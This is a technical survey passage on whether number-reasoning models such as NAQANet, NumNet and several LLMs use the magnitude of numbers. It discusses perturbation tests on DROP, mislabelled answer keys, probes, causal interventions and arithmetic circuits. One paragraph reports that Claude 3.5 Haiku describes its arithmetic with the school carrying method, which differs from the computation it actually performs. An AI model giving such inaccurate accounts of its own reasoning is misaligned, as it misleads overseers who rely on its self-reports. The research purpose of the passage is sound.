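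Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to unfamiliar numbers. The median quantity in the DROP training data is 27, so models see almost nothing like a field goal of 4,500 yards in training. Models built on BERT also split long numerals into pieces, sometimes inconsistently. For example, 21260 becomes "212" and "60", while 21262 becomes "212", "6" and "2". As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose E-digit, a notation that spells out each digit with its place.

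The NumNet result supports the view that the losses have little to do with the order of the numbers. If every field goal in a passage is made a hundred times longer, the model's number-comparing component still identifies the same one as the longest. Yet NumNet lost more than half its score. The new numerals must have disrupted the rest of the network, which determines what each number refers to.

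GenBERT can also fail at the arithmetic. It writes out its answers digit by digit without a calculator, so it may choose the right numbers and then add them incorrectly. NAQANet can't make that mistake, so its losses in accuracy are a cleaner measure of the network's choices.

The program also left some numbers unchanged. In an example from the paper, a population density of 48 people per square mile becomes 4,800, but the equivalent figure of 19 per square kilometre stays the same. If the program had changed the 21 in the list of field goals but missed the other three distances, the shortest kick would have become the longest, at 2,100 yards. Inconsistent changes like these may explain some of the losses.

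### When the answer key is wrong

Anyone who changes the text of a passage must also change the answer key. This is simple when every number is multiplied by the same factor, such as 100, because any sum or difference of those numbers is multiplied by that factor too.

Addition is different. Suppose a question has the answer s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + …, with the same kind of coefficients as in the sign head. Adding N to every number gives

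new answer = old answer + N × (s₁ + s₂ + …)

The coefficients in a difference between two numbers add up to zero, so the answer doesn't change. A sum of two numbers rises by 2N. Only an answer that is itself a single number from the passage rises by N. For Kris Brown, who kicked field goals of 53 and 24 yards, adding 10 to every number has these effects:

| Question | Original answer | Correct answer after the change | Original answer plus 10 |
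|---|---|---|---|
| How long was his longest field goal? | 53 | 63 | 63 |
| How much longer was his first than his second? | 29 | 29 | 39 |
| How many yards were they in total? | 77 | 97 | 87 |
| How many did he kick? | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Kim and colleagues write that they apply the same change to the numbers in the passage, the question and the answer. They justify this with the distributive law, by which 100 × (a + b) equals 100a + 100b, and add that the same law applies to their other changes. The law doesn't apply to adding 10 or 100. If they labelled the data as they describe, a model that correctly answers 29 to the second question is marked wrong, because the answer key has 39.

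They make one exception for answers from 0 to 9, where they accept both the original answer and the changed one to protect counting questions. The exception also covers small differences, such as the 4 yards between Longwell's two longest kicks, but not differences of 10 or more.

Wrong labels may have affected Kim and colleagues' results. NAQANet lost 5.6 points when they added 10 to numbers in the passage, but only 1.5 when Wallace and colleagues added between 1 and 20 and kept the answer key correct. The original score was 49.2 in both studies, and Kim and colleagues changed fewer of the numbers, so their loss should have been smaller.

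The other hint that wrong labels caused part of the drop is that adding 100 lowered the scores of NumNet and NumNet+ by only 0.4 and 0.1 points more than adding 10 did. Unfamiliar numerals should do more damage when a 53-yard field goal becomes 153 yards than when it becomes 63 yards, whereas a wrong label lowers the score equally in both cases.

NAQANet and GenBERT lost another 3 to 4 points with the larger shift, so labels can't be the whole explanation. The tagging errors could also have contributed. The results for multiplication are more reliable, but the paper doesn't explain how the answer key treats differences between dates, such as the number of years between two battles, which should stay the same because the years did not change. *Dataset DROP for Extrapolation*, which appears to be the study's data page, lists six versions of the test set, two more than the paper reports. Anyone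 reusing them should recompute the answers first.

### A model that never receives the numbers

*Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces DNC (diagnosing numerical capabilities), a framework of eight kinds of change. Two of them alter the size of numbers. "Noise" adds a random decimal digit, so that $20 might become $20.2, and "Distribution" adds a separate random amount to each number, about 1,000 on average. The researchers left both out of their tests on DROP because of the same labelling problem. DROP doesn't record which numbers an answer came from, so the answer can't be recomputed after the numbers change. They also skipped two changes that rewrite the question or reorder the sentences.

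That left four changes for DROP. Xu and colleagues applied them to the questions with numerical answers and tested BART and T5, two pretrained models that write out the answer directly:

| Change | Example | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 50.4% | 49.4% |
| Write numerals as words | fifty-three | −14.7 points | −10.6 points |
| Add ".0" | 53.0 | −11.1 | −7.7 |
| Add an irrelevant number in brackets | 53 (not 119) | −13.3 | −9.6 |
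| Add an irrelevant sentence with numbers | "Frank had $16." | −11.7 | −11.8 |

None of these changes affects the size of any number that the answer depends on. The drops in performance show that the models are sensitive to how numbers are written and to distracting numbers, but not whether they can identify 53 as larger than 33.

The most informative result in the study comes from school word problems. Xu and colleagues used ASDiv-A, whose problems come with the correct equation, so that working out new answers is easy. They trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version read the numerals as usual. For the other, they replaced each number with a placeholder such as NUM1 or NUM2, had the model write an equation with the placeholders, and put the numbers back in afterwards. The table shows the share of correct final answers:

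| Change | GPT-2 with numerals | GPT-2 with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 57.4% |
| Add ".0" | −10.7 points | 0 |
| Add a random decimal digit | −9.0 | 0 |
| Add about 1,000 | −13.1 | 0 |
| Add an irrelevant number in brackets | −11.5 | −35.3 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence with numbers | −28.7 | −45.9 |

The placeholder version has no information about the size of the numbers, so its rule can't depend on their values. Its score did not drop under either of the two changes that Xu and colleagues designed to diagnose "Number Value Understanding". A model can therefore pass a number-changing test perfectly without any information about magnitude. The placeholder version also beat the ordinary version by 12.3 points before any change. The test set has only 122 problems, so that lead amounts to 15 problems, but the zeros in the right-hand column don't depend on sample size.

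The "Distribution" change doesn't even preserve the numbers' order. It adds a different random amount to each number, with a standard deviation of 300, so two numbers that are only a few units apart will swap order nearly half the time. A boy who had $16 and was left with $8 after buying toys might now end up with more money than he started with. The placeholder version would still write NUM1 − NUM2 and be marked correct, because in these problems the story determines the equation. Reversing the order can expose a rule that ignores the numbers' values only when the correct expression depends on which number is larger.

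The placeholder version did far worse than the ordinary one when irrelevant numbers were present. This may be because it couldn't use the numbers' values to judge which ones fitted the story. An extra number may also have disrupted the numbering, so that NUM2 no longer meant what it usually meant in training.

Models in this field are often designed to work without the actual numbers. The solver in *Solving Math Word Problems with Double-Decoder Transformer* (2019) writes equations with symbols and never receives the values. *WARM* (2021) replaces every number in the problem with the same token.

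The same experiment on DROP would give a direct estimate of how many questions a model can answer from the words alone. Liu and colleagues' model, which tags numbers as N9 or N10 but leaves the numerals in the text, would need only a small change. The tester would have to train the model with placeholders from the start, because a model trained on numerals might fail the test only because the placeholders were unfamiliar. A third version could number the placeholders by rank, so that the smallest number in the passage is always N1. If the model scored higher with these than with placeholders numbered by position, the difference would show how much the ranking contributes. No published study appears to have hidden the numerals in DROP's arithmetic questions in any of these ways.

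### Reversing an order

A good reversal changes which number is larger and as little else as possible. In the football passage with field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards, a tester could raise the 33 to 58, which makes 58 the correct answer to "How many yards was the longest field goal?" A model that had learned to pick Kris Brown's first kick, or that was biased towards the numeral 53, would still answer 53.

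A wrong answer after the first edit might result from the edit itself, so a second edit changes the 33 to 48 as a control. Both new numerals have two digits and are plausible lengths for a field goal, but with 48 the 53-yard kick is still the longest. A model that compares the numbers by size should answer 58 after the first edit and 53 after the second.

As with any change of numbers, the new ones must fit the wording of the passage and the question. Two other things can spoil such a test:

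- The new answer may be a common one. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that 2 is the most frequent answer to DROP questions beginning "How many".
- Another pair of numbers in the passage may happen to give the new answer.

Most of DROP's subtraction questions don't allow an ordinary reversal, because their wording already gives the order. A question asking how many more people than households a town has, for example, has no correct answer if the town has more households, but the model's response would still be informative. Suppose a tester swaps the two figures in the passage with 218,590 people and 79,667 households. A sign head that follows the wording gives the plus to the people and the minus to the households, so the calculator returns 79,667 − 218,590 = −138,923. If the sign head instead gives the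 plus to the larger number, the calculator returns 138,923.

This would directly test the argument about the two Super Bowl years, that NAQANet can choose its signs from the words around each number. It reuses the same two numerals, so unfamiliarity is not much of a problem. A mixed result would be interesting too, since a model might follow the wording when it is clear and rely on the numbers' size when it isn't. No published study seems to have reversed the order of the numbers in DROP's addition and subtraction questions, either in this way or in questions like the one about Longwell.

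*Reflection of Thought* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) changes the numbers in a passage to work out which calculation underlies a language model's answers. If a passage contains 10,477 and 7,459, the method replaces them with small numbers such as 10 and 7, which the model handles more reliably, and records the model's answer, 3. After several such replacements, it searches for an expression that fits all the answers, here x₁ − x₂, and applies it to the original numbers to get 3,018.

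Before this, they find out which numbers matter by changing each one slightly, such as from 98.5 to 98.6, and checking whether the answer changes. The same method works well on a sign head. If raising a number by 1 raises the answer by 1, its coefficient is +1, and if the answer falls by 1, its coefficient is −1, as long as the edit doesn't change the model's choice of signs.

Zhou, Dong and colleagues try to keep the replacement numbers in the same order by size as the originals, to disturb the model as little as possible. If the first number is always the larger one, "first minus second" and "larger minus smaller" give the same answer. Replacing the pair with 7 and 10 would distinguish the two rules, because the first gives −3 and the second gives 3.

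### Reversals in existing test sets

The closest thing to a published order-reversing test on DROP is part of a contrast set, which Gardner and colleagues define as a group of questions that experts create by slightly editing an existing test question, usually so that the right answer changes. For DROP, three researchers spent about 16 hours writing 947 such questions, grouped into 623 sets. MTMSN scored 79.9 F1 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones. It answered every question correctly, including the original, in only 39.0% of the sets.

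The researchers made three kinds of edit, and they sorted a sample of 100 edited questions by kind:

| Edit | Share of sample | MTMSN's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a step of reasoning | 38% | 67.5 |
| Inverting part of the question, such as "shortest" to "longest" | 37% | 53.2 |
| Changing the order of events | 25% | 47.3 |

The last row includes edits that swap the dates of two events. In the question about whether Charles travelled to Castile or Barcelona first, a swap would put Barcelona in 1517 and Castile in 1518, changing the right answer to Barcelona. But the row also includes edits that only change the order in which the question or the passage mentions the events, and Gardner and colleagues don't report the date swaps separately.

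With only 25 questions, the score of 47.3 could easily be off by ten points or more. If most of these questions offer two choices, it is about what random guessing would achieve. Gardner and colleagues note that DROP's questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. MTMSN may have learned to rely on this pattern, and all three ways of changing the order of events can break it. The low score is therefore a reason to doubt that MTMSN compares dates reliably, but it doesn't measure how often the model does so.

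Part of the overall drop could also be because the edited questions are harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of their ten datasets by answering edited questions themselves, and on three of the four they did nearly as well as on the originals. They did not run this check on DROP. Still, MTMSN did best on the questions with an added step, the edit most likely to make a question harder. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has the ability being tested, because nobody can write every possible variation.

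Other tests change the question instead of the numbers. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) describes a program that breaks a question into steps, changes one of them, and writes a new question. The program produced about 61,000 new questions from DROP's development set, and one of its edits changes the comparison in questions that compare two things. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) tests comparison by replacing the comparative adjective with its opposite, such as "larger" with "smaller".

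Both methods avoid strange numbers and implausible passages, and the first takes so little effort that it can produce tens of thousands of questions. They can detect a model that always picks the first option, but not one that relies on general knowledge, such as that towns have more people than households. The tester has to reverse the numbers to detect that reliance.

Newer work has moved towards edits that people made for reasons other than testing models. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced passages with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs. On DROP, 13 language models lost 22% of their score on average, the largest average loss among seven datasets. Individual losses ranged from 8% to 43%, and both extremes came from small Llama 3.2 models. Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that such edits significantly impair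 discrete reasoning.

It provides little evidence about number size, though, because questions were kept only if their answers still appeared somewhere in the edited passage. The answer to a subtraction usually doesn't appear in the passage, so this filter must have removed most of the arithmetic questions. It can also let wrong labels through. If an editor corrects a population figure, the right answer to a question about a difference may change from 12 to 15, but if 12 appears elsewhere in the passage, the question is kept with 12 still marked as correct. Templates avoid this problem by generating the answer together with the numbers, as in GSM-Symbolic, a later set of school math problems for language models.

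### What each change can separate

The table below shows how the changes affect four kinds of model on the question "How many yards was the longest field goal?", asked about the passage with kicks of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards. All four answer correctly with the original numbers. One uses only the words, for instance by picking Kris Brown's first kick. Another has learned which numerals are often correct answers, such as 53. The other two compare the numbers, but one can do so only for numbers like those in its training data. "Right" means the model selects the correct kick.

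| Change to the passage | Uses only the words | Favours certain numerals | Compares familiar numbers | Compares any numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every number | Right | May fail | Right | Right |
| Multiply every number by 100 | Right | May fail | May fail | Right |
| Write the numbers as words | Right | May fail | May fail | Right |
| Replace the numbers with placeholders | Right | Has to guess | Has to guess | Has to guess |
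| Raise the 33 to 48 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Raise the 33 to 58 | Wrong | Probably wrong | Right | Right |
| Raise the 33 to 58, then multiply every number by 100 | Wrong | May fail | May fail | Right |

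## Looking for number size inside the model

NAQANet can use a number's size only if the vector for its numeral contains information about that size. After the model did unexpectedly well on comparison questions, Wallace and colleagues looked for this information in the vectors. Other researchers have since looked for it in the internal states of larger language models. Changing the numbers in a passage can show that a model responds to the numerals, and examining its internal representations can help show whether it responds to their size.

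### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that researchers train on another model's internal states, without changing that other model. To look for number size in word vectors, they might train the probe to output 71 from the vector for "71", and do the same for several hundred other numerals. They then test the probe on numerals left out of its training. If its answers are roughly right, it can't have memorised them, so the vectors must vary with size in some regular way.

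A probe's good fit can be meaningless if the probe isn't tested on numbers left out of its training. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, a 2026 study of language models, fitted a probe to internal states with 4,096 entries each, using only 26 magnitudes. With so many entries, a probe can match any 26 values. This one fitted perfectly at every layer, so the researchers had to find other ways to tell which layers mattered.

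A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, checked for this with questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" They trained one probe to recover the numbers in the question and another to recover a random number of the same length that the language model had never received. The first probe did consistently better. They also tried to recover the second number in the question from positions before it appears. The errors were about as large as for the random number, as expected, because the model had not yet received the second number.

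### Three probes for word vectors

Wallace and colleagues gave their probes three tasks:

- Find the largest of five numbers.
- Give a number's value.
- Give the sum of two numbers.

The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the whole numbers in a range to training and 20% to testing and averaged the results over five such splits.

If each list in the first task held five random numbers from 0 to 9,999, the largest would exceed the next largest by about 1,700 on average, and a very rough estimate of each number would usually be enough to find the largest. Wallace and colleagues therefore built each list from numbers close to one another, so that the probe needed finer information.

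The table shows results for numbers from 0 to 9,999. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

| Vectors given to the probe | Largest of five | Error in value | Error in sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random vector for each number | 21% | 2,883 | 4,389 |
| BERT | 52% | 432 | 455 |
| GloVe | 72% | 174 | 180 |
| NAQANet's full word vectors | 72% | 62 | 90 |
| NAQANet's character network only | 82% | 35 | 61 |
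| An untrained character network | 84% | 44 | 69 |
| A character network trained on the task | 88% | 12 | 15 |

Random vectors scored about the same as guessing. Picking one of five numbers at random succeeds 20% of the time, and always answering 5,000 gives an error in value of about 2,887. All the other vectors did much better, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that standard word vectors capture numeracy.

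The 84% for the untrained character network complicates that conclusion. The network's weights are random, but the vector it produces for "4312" still depends on which digit is in which place, and the digits and their places determine the number's size. The probe trained on thousands of numerals, which was apparently enough for it to learn how decimal notation works. The 84% therefore comes from the notation and the probe. A high score shows only that someone could work out the size from the vectors, as they could from the printed numeral.

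A fair baseline must use the same information as the vectors being tested. GloVe has one vector per word and ignores spelling, so the right baseline for its 72% is the 21% for random vectors. GloVe vectors must therefore encode a good deal about number size, learned from the words around numerals in text.

NAQANet's character network should be compared with the untrained one. It scored 82% against the untrained network's 84%, but both figures vary by two or three points between splits. Its error in value was somewhat smaller, at 35 against 44. So after training on DROP, the order of numbers was about as easy to recover from NAQANet's character network as from a random one. NAQANet's later layers could still have learned to decode numerals, as the probe did, but these results are not evidence that they had.

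BERT's 52% is well below the untrained network's score, even though BERT had trained on a huge amount of text. Wallace and colleagues suspect the cause is BERT's inconsistent splitting of numerals. The probe did much better on BERT with numbers from 0 to 99, finding the largest number 95% of the time.

A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, though. Wallace and colleagues also replaced each vector with a single entry, the logarithm of the number. This contains the exact size, yet the probe found the largest of five numbers only 68% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, 8,312 and 8,320 are almost the same, and the probe had trouble separating them.

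### Outside the training range

The probes did much worse on numbers larger than those they had trained on. After training on numbers from 0 to 150, they had to find the largest of five numbers between 151 and 160. Probes scored 19% with GloVe vectors, 35% with BERT and 31% with NAQANet's vectors, while guessing would score 20%. The untrained character network scored 80%, but this fell to 41% when the test numbers went up to 200.

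In another test, probes trained to predict the values of numbers from −500 to 500 were tested on numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. With BERT's vectors, the predictions for large numbers mostly stayed close to the highest value in training. With vectors from word2vec, a method similar to GloVe, the predictions went down as the numbers went up.

Much of this failure must come from the probes. The GloVe vector for 155 is the same whether the probe is trained on numbers up to 150 or up to 999, and the probe trained up to 999 found the largest number 78% of the time. The vectors contained the information, but the rule the probe learned from numbers up to 150 didn't work for 155. NAQANet's later layers also had to learn a rule from a limited range of numbers, which may explain why NAQANet did badly when Wallace and colleagues enlarged the numbers in the passages.

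### A gap between internal states and answers

Yuchi and colleagues compared what probes can recover from language models with the models' answers. They asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Each of these questions paired a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

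Their first probe estimates a number's logarithm to base 2, a scale on which each doubling adds 1, so that 512 is 9 and 1,024 is 10. It is linear, which means that it only multiplies each entry of the internal state h by a weight and adds up the results:

log₂(number) ≈ w · h + b

For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3%, or roughly 13 for a number such as 580. This is good evidence that the size of numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation lies along a single direction in the model's internal states. On numbers in real scientific papers, the median error rose to about 19%. The probe also had to be trained on both notations. When trained on ordinary numerals alone, it accounted for only 56% of the variation in the size of numbers in scientific notation. When trained on scientific notation alone, it accounted for 34% of the variation in the size of ordinary numerals.

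The second probe is a linear classifier that takes the internal state at the end of the question and decides which number is larger. It was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The table gives the percentage correct for the classifier and for the models' answers under three conditions:

| Model | Classifier | Answers after one example | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
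|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

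GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, answered 94.2% correctly. Its internal states aren't public, so Yuchi and colleagues couldn't probe it.

Comparing the first two columns is not quite fair, because the classifier was trained on 8,000 pairs with the right answers, while the models received one worked example in the prompt. Some models seem to have copied the position of the answer in that example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, and when the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B switched to the first number every time. All the models improved with more examples, up to about five.

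The comparison is fairer when the models get the same training as the classifier. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further, on the same 8,000 pairs. The models' average rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, closing most of the gap with the classifier's 96.4%. The original gap still shows that a model can contain enough information to rank two numbers but fail to use it in its answer.

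They then tested whether improving the internal states would improve the answers. Training works by reducing a loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. They added the classifier's loss to the usual one:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

The model could now reduce its loss in two ways, by giving better answers and by making the right ranking easier to recover from its internal states. Average accuracy rose by another 3.2 points, to 94.8%, but about half of the total gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Llama-2-7B hardly changed, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse.

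Yuchi and colleagues infer that a better internal representation of number size leads to better answers. That may be right, but the added loss also trains the model a second time on which number is larger. Some of the gain could come from that extra training, regardless of how it affects the representation. They caution that a probe can show that a model represents information without showing that the model uses it, and that they did not edit the internal states while a model was answering.

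### Changing the internal states

In an intervention, researchers change part of a model's internal state during a run and check whether the output changes as it should. If a probe can find a number's size in some state, but changing the encoded size doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't using the size there.

Zhu and colleagues give a simple example with Mistral-7B. The model correctly answers that 5678 + 1234 is 6912. They ran it again with 9999 in place of 5678 and saved its internal states. Finally, they returned to the original question and, at one digit of 5678, replaced the state in the eighth layer with the saved one. They did this for each digit in turn:

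| State replaced | Model's answer | Sum that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| At the 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| At the 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| At the 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| At the 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

A probe at each digit can recover the approximate value of the numeral so far, which is 567 at the third digit of 5678 and 999 at the third digit of 9999. If the model had used that running value, replacing the third state in 5678 with the one from 9999 would have produced 9998, but only the third digit changed. Zhu and colleagues also found that probes could recover the first number from words later in the question. Replacing the states at those words had almost no effect on the answer, so the model didn't need the value they contained.

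In a second experiment, the researchers pushed the internal states along the direction their probe had found for the size of the answer. With the most effective layers, the answer became larger in 73% of questions, far more often than when they pushed the state along its own direction. The direction therefore has some influence on the answer. But any larger answer counted as a success, even one that was far too large. For 2936 + 3519, the answer went from 6455 to 12515.

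Two studies address the gap between what a probe finds in a model and what the model uses. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that internal representations become readable before they become causal. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to pick out features that interventions show to be unfaithful.

### How GPT-2 completes a range of years

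In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used interventions to study how the small version of GPT-2 compares numbers. They gave it unfinished sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They scored it by subtracting the total probability of the other years from that of the years after 32. The score averaged 81.7% across 10,000 such sentences, so GPT-2 strongly preferred valid years.

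To find the parts of the network responsible, they worked as follows:

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and recorded the score.
2. They ran it on the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year.
3. They repeated the original run, but made one component contribute to the output what it would have contributed for 1701. A component that normally favours years after 32 would now favour years after 01, including wrong ones such as 1715.
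4. They measured how far the score fell, and did the same for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers.
5. They traced the important components back to the earlier parts that fed them, using the same method.

This led to a small circuit, or set of connected components. A few attention heads pass the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the later feed-forward layers raise the probability of the years after it. The score was still 72.7% when only this circuit received the original year and the rest of the model received 1701. It fell to −36.6% when these inputs were swapped. GPT-2's preference for later years therefore depends heavily on this circuit.

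In GPT-2, the states entering the feed-forward layers place the starting years in order. But when Hanna and colleagues removed all linearly recoverable information about the year from the attention heads' output, the score fell only to 64.7%. GPT-2 seems to use much of the year information in some other form, so the ordering alone would overstate its own importance.

The circuit also responds to sentences where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should predict an earlier year, but it used the same circuit and predicted a later one. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. It might be a table of which years come after which, used only when certain wording triggers it. GPT-2 used the order of the years but got the relation in the sentence wrong. The suspected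 shortcut in the sign head is almost the reverse, because a sign head could follow the relation in the words and ignore the order.

### How language models encode and add numbers

A model could represent a number by its separate digits instead of by its position on a line from small to large. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that the errors of Llama 3 8B didn't look like those of a system that places numbers slightly inaccurately on such a line. When the model added several numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last. It might be wrong by exactly 100 rather than by 1 or 2. When it compared numbers that differed in one digit, its error rate was 6% for a difference in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If it had relied on an imprecise line, a difference in the units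 should have been by far the hardest to detect.

They propose that the model represents each digit separately as a point on a circle. The digit d lies at an angle of 36° × d, so 0 and 9 are neighbours and each digit is opposite the one that differs from it by 5. Probes for these circles recovered all the digits of 91% of unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that treated the whole number as a single point on a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

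An intervention gave partial support. Moving the tens digit of 375 to the opposite side of its circle should turn the number into 325. Llama 3 8B produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random replacement would be correct 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore clearly affect the output, but the model must have other sources of information about the number.

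If a model had only these circles, the distance between the points for 9 and 0 wouldn't show that 9 is larger. The model would need a further step that compares digits, starting with the leftmost. Although the digits determine a number's size, a model can represent all of them without making this comparison.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models. They describe each number a with nine values. One is a itself, which grows steadily. The others are its positions on four circles, given by

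cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle with T = 10 gives the last digit. A line and a circle together form a helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into the helix for the sum, much as turning a clock's hand adds hours.

They tested this by giving GPT-J, one of the models, a sum with the wrong first number and then inserting the internal state for the right one. This raised the correct answer's raw score by 8.34. Inserting only the part that fits the nine values raised it by 7.21, and inserting only the circles, without the line, raised it by 6.83. So the periodic parts account for most of the effect in addition. Size may still play a role, because the circle with T = 100 also puts the numbers from 0 to 99 in order. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained less of the effect, and the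 model probably uses something else as well.

Discovering these periodic patterns also changed the results of probing. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes based on waves and recovered numbers almost perfectly from the word vectors of several models. The paper concludes that earlier probes had greatly underestimated how accurately these vectors represent numbers. One model, OLMo 2 32B, didn't follow the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found similar waves in six models when the numbers appeared in ordinary sentences.

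In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons and described addition and subtraction as the combined effect of many simple rules. When Llama 3 8B solves 226 − 68, one neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron solves the problem, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest.

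To check that these neurons matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still got many of the affected problems right because several other rules applied to each one. When it made mistakes, the relevant neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support, although there was no shortage of them.

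Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses their last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it handles number size.

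These descriptions are more compatible than they may seem. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 indicates approximate size, and one that responds to even numbers tracks the same property as the circle with T = 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic patterns are part of the mechanism, but not all of it. This evidence suggests that approximate size is one of several things a model may use in arithmetic. However, most of these experiments used short sums of small whole numbers, and none required the model to first find the right numbers in a long passage.

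### What a test of the sign head would look like

A sign head suits an intervention because its output is easy to inspect, and the calculator uses the original numbers even when the vectors are changed. A tester could take the passage with field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards and the question about the longest one. They would first train a probe to find a direction for size in NAQANet's word vectors. Wallace and colleagues found that linear probes work nearly as well as more complex ones for numbers below 100, so such a direction should exist for field goals. The tester would then move the vector for "33" along that direction until the probe's estimate reached about 58.

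This edit has to come early in the network. The sign head scores each number separately, so changing the vector for 33 just before the sign head could not affect the sign of 53. If the change comes before the encoding layers, attention can carry the new size to the other positions, and the model might then compare the numbers again.

The predictions would be:

| Edit to the vector for "33" | If the signs depend on size | If they depend only on the words |
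|---|---|---|
| Push its size up to about 58 | The plus moves from 53 to 33 | The plus stays on 53 |
| Push its size up to about 48 | The plus stays on 53 | The plus stays on 53 |
| Push it equally far in a random direction | The plus stays on 53 | The plus stays on 53 |

The test needs pushes in random directions as a control because any large change could disrupt the model. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* describes a similar design for language models, with 200 comparison questions, four push strengths and ten random control directions.

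The same edit could test whether NAQANet chooses its signs for the two Super Bowl years from the words alone. If it does, it should keep the plus on 2003 even when the edit raises the apparent size of 1997 above that of 2003. Years would be harder to test than field goals, because linear probes do worse on larger ranges and may not give a reliable direction for the edit.

Wallace and colleagues came closest to this in their stress test, which also edited vectors inside NAQANet. But that test kept the numbers in order and replaced whole vectors, so a number's identity and familiarity changed along with its size. It is unclear whether anyone has changed only the apparent size of one number and then checked the signs.

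## Changing the model or its training so that size matters

A developer who finds that a model ignores the size of numbers can change the network, the notation for numbers or the training data. Any of these changes may raise the model's score without making it use size. DROP training rewards right answers, and a rule that ignores the numbers' values answers most subtraction questions correctly, so the model may not use better information about size. A change may also help only because the model has been trained on a wider range of numbers.

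The models in the early experiments, from 2019 to 2021, are now outdated, but their designers could remove one component, retrain the model and measure how much its performance dropped.

### Supplying the order of the numbers

NAQANet receives no direct information about which of two numbers is larger, so Ran and colleagues built NumNet to supply it. Ordinary software first compares the numbers and passes the results to the network as a graph. Each occurrence of a number in the question or passage gets its own node. Every node sends a message to every other node along a link labeled "greater" if the sender's number is larger than the receiver's, and "not greater" otherwise.

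Each node starts with a vector vᵢ, which encodes the numeral in its context. One round of message passing has three steps:

1. The network gives each number j a relevance weight between 0 and 1: αⱼ = sigmoid(W_v vⱼ + b_v)
2. It averages the messages that reach number i from its Nᵢ neighbours: mᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) × Σⱼ αⱼ W^r vⱼ
3. It adds the result to what the node already contained: vᵢ′ = ReLU(W_f vᵢ + mᵢ + b_f)

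Sigmoid maps any value to between 0 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The network learns every W and b in training. The matrix W^r depends on the link. There are eight such matrices, one for each combination of the link's label, whether the sender is from the question or the passage, and whether the receiver is. The numbers themselves do not appear in these formulas and only determine which matrix applies.

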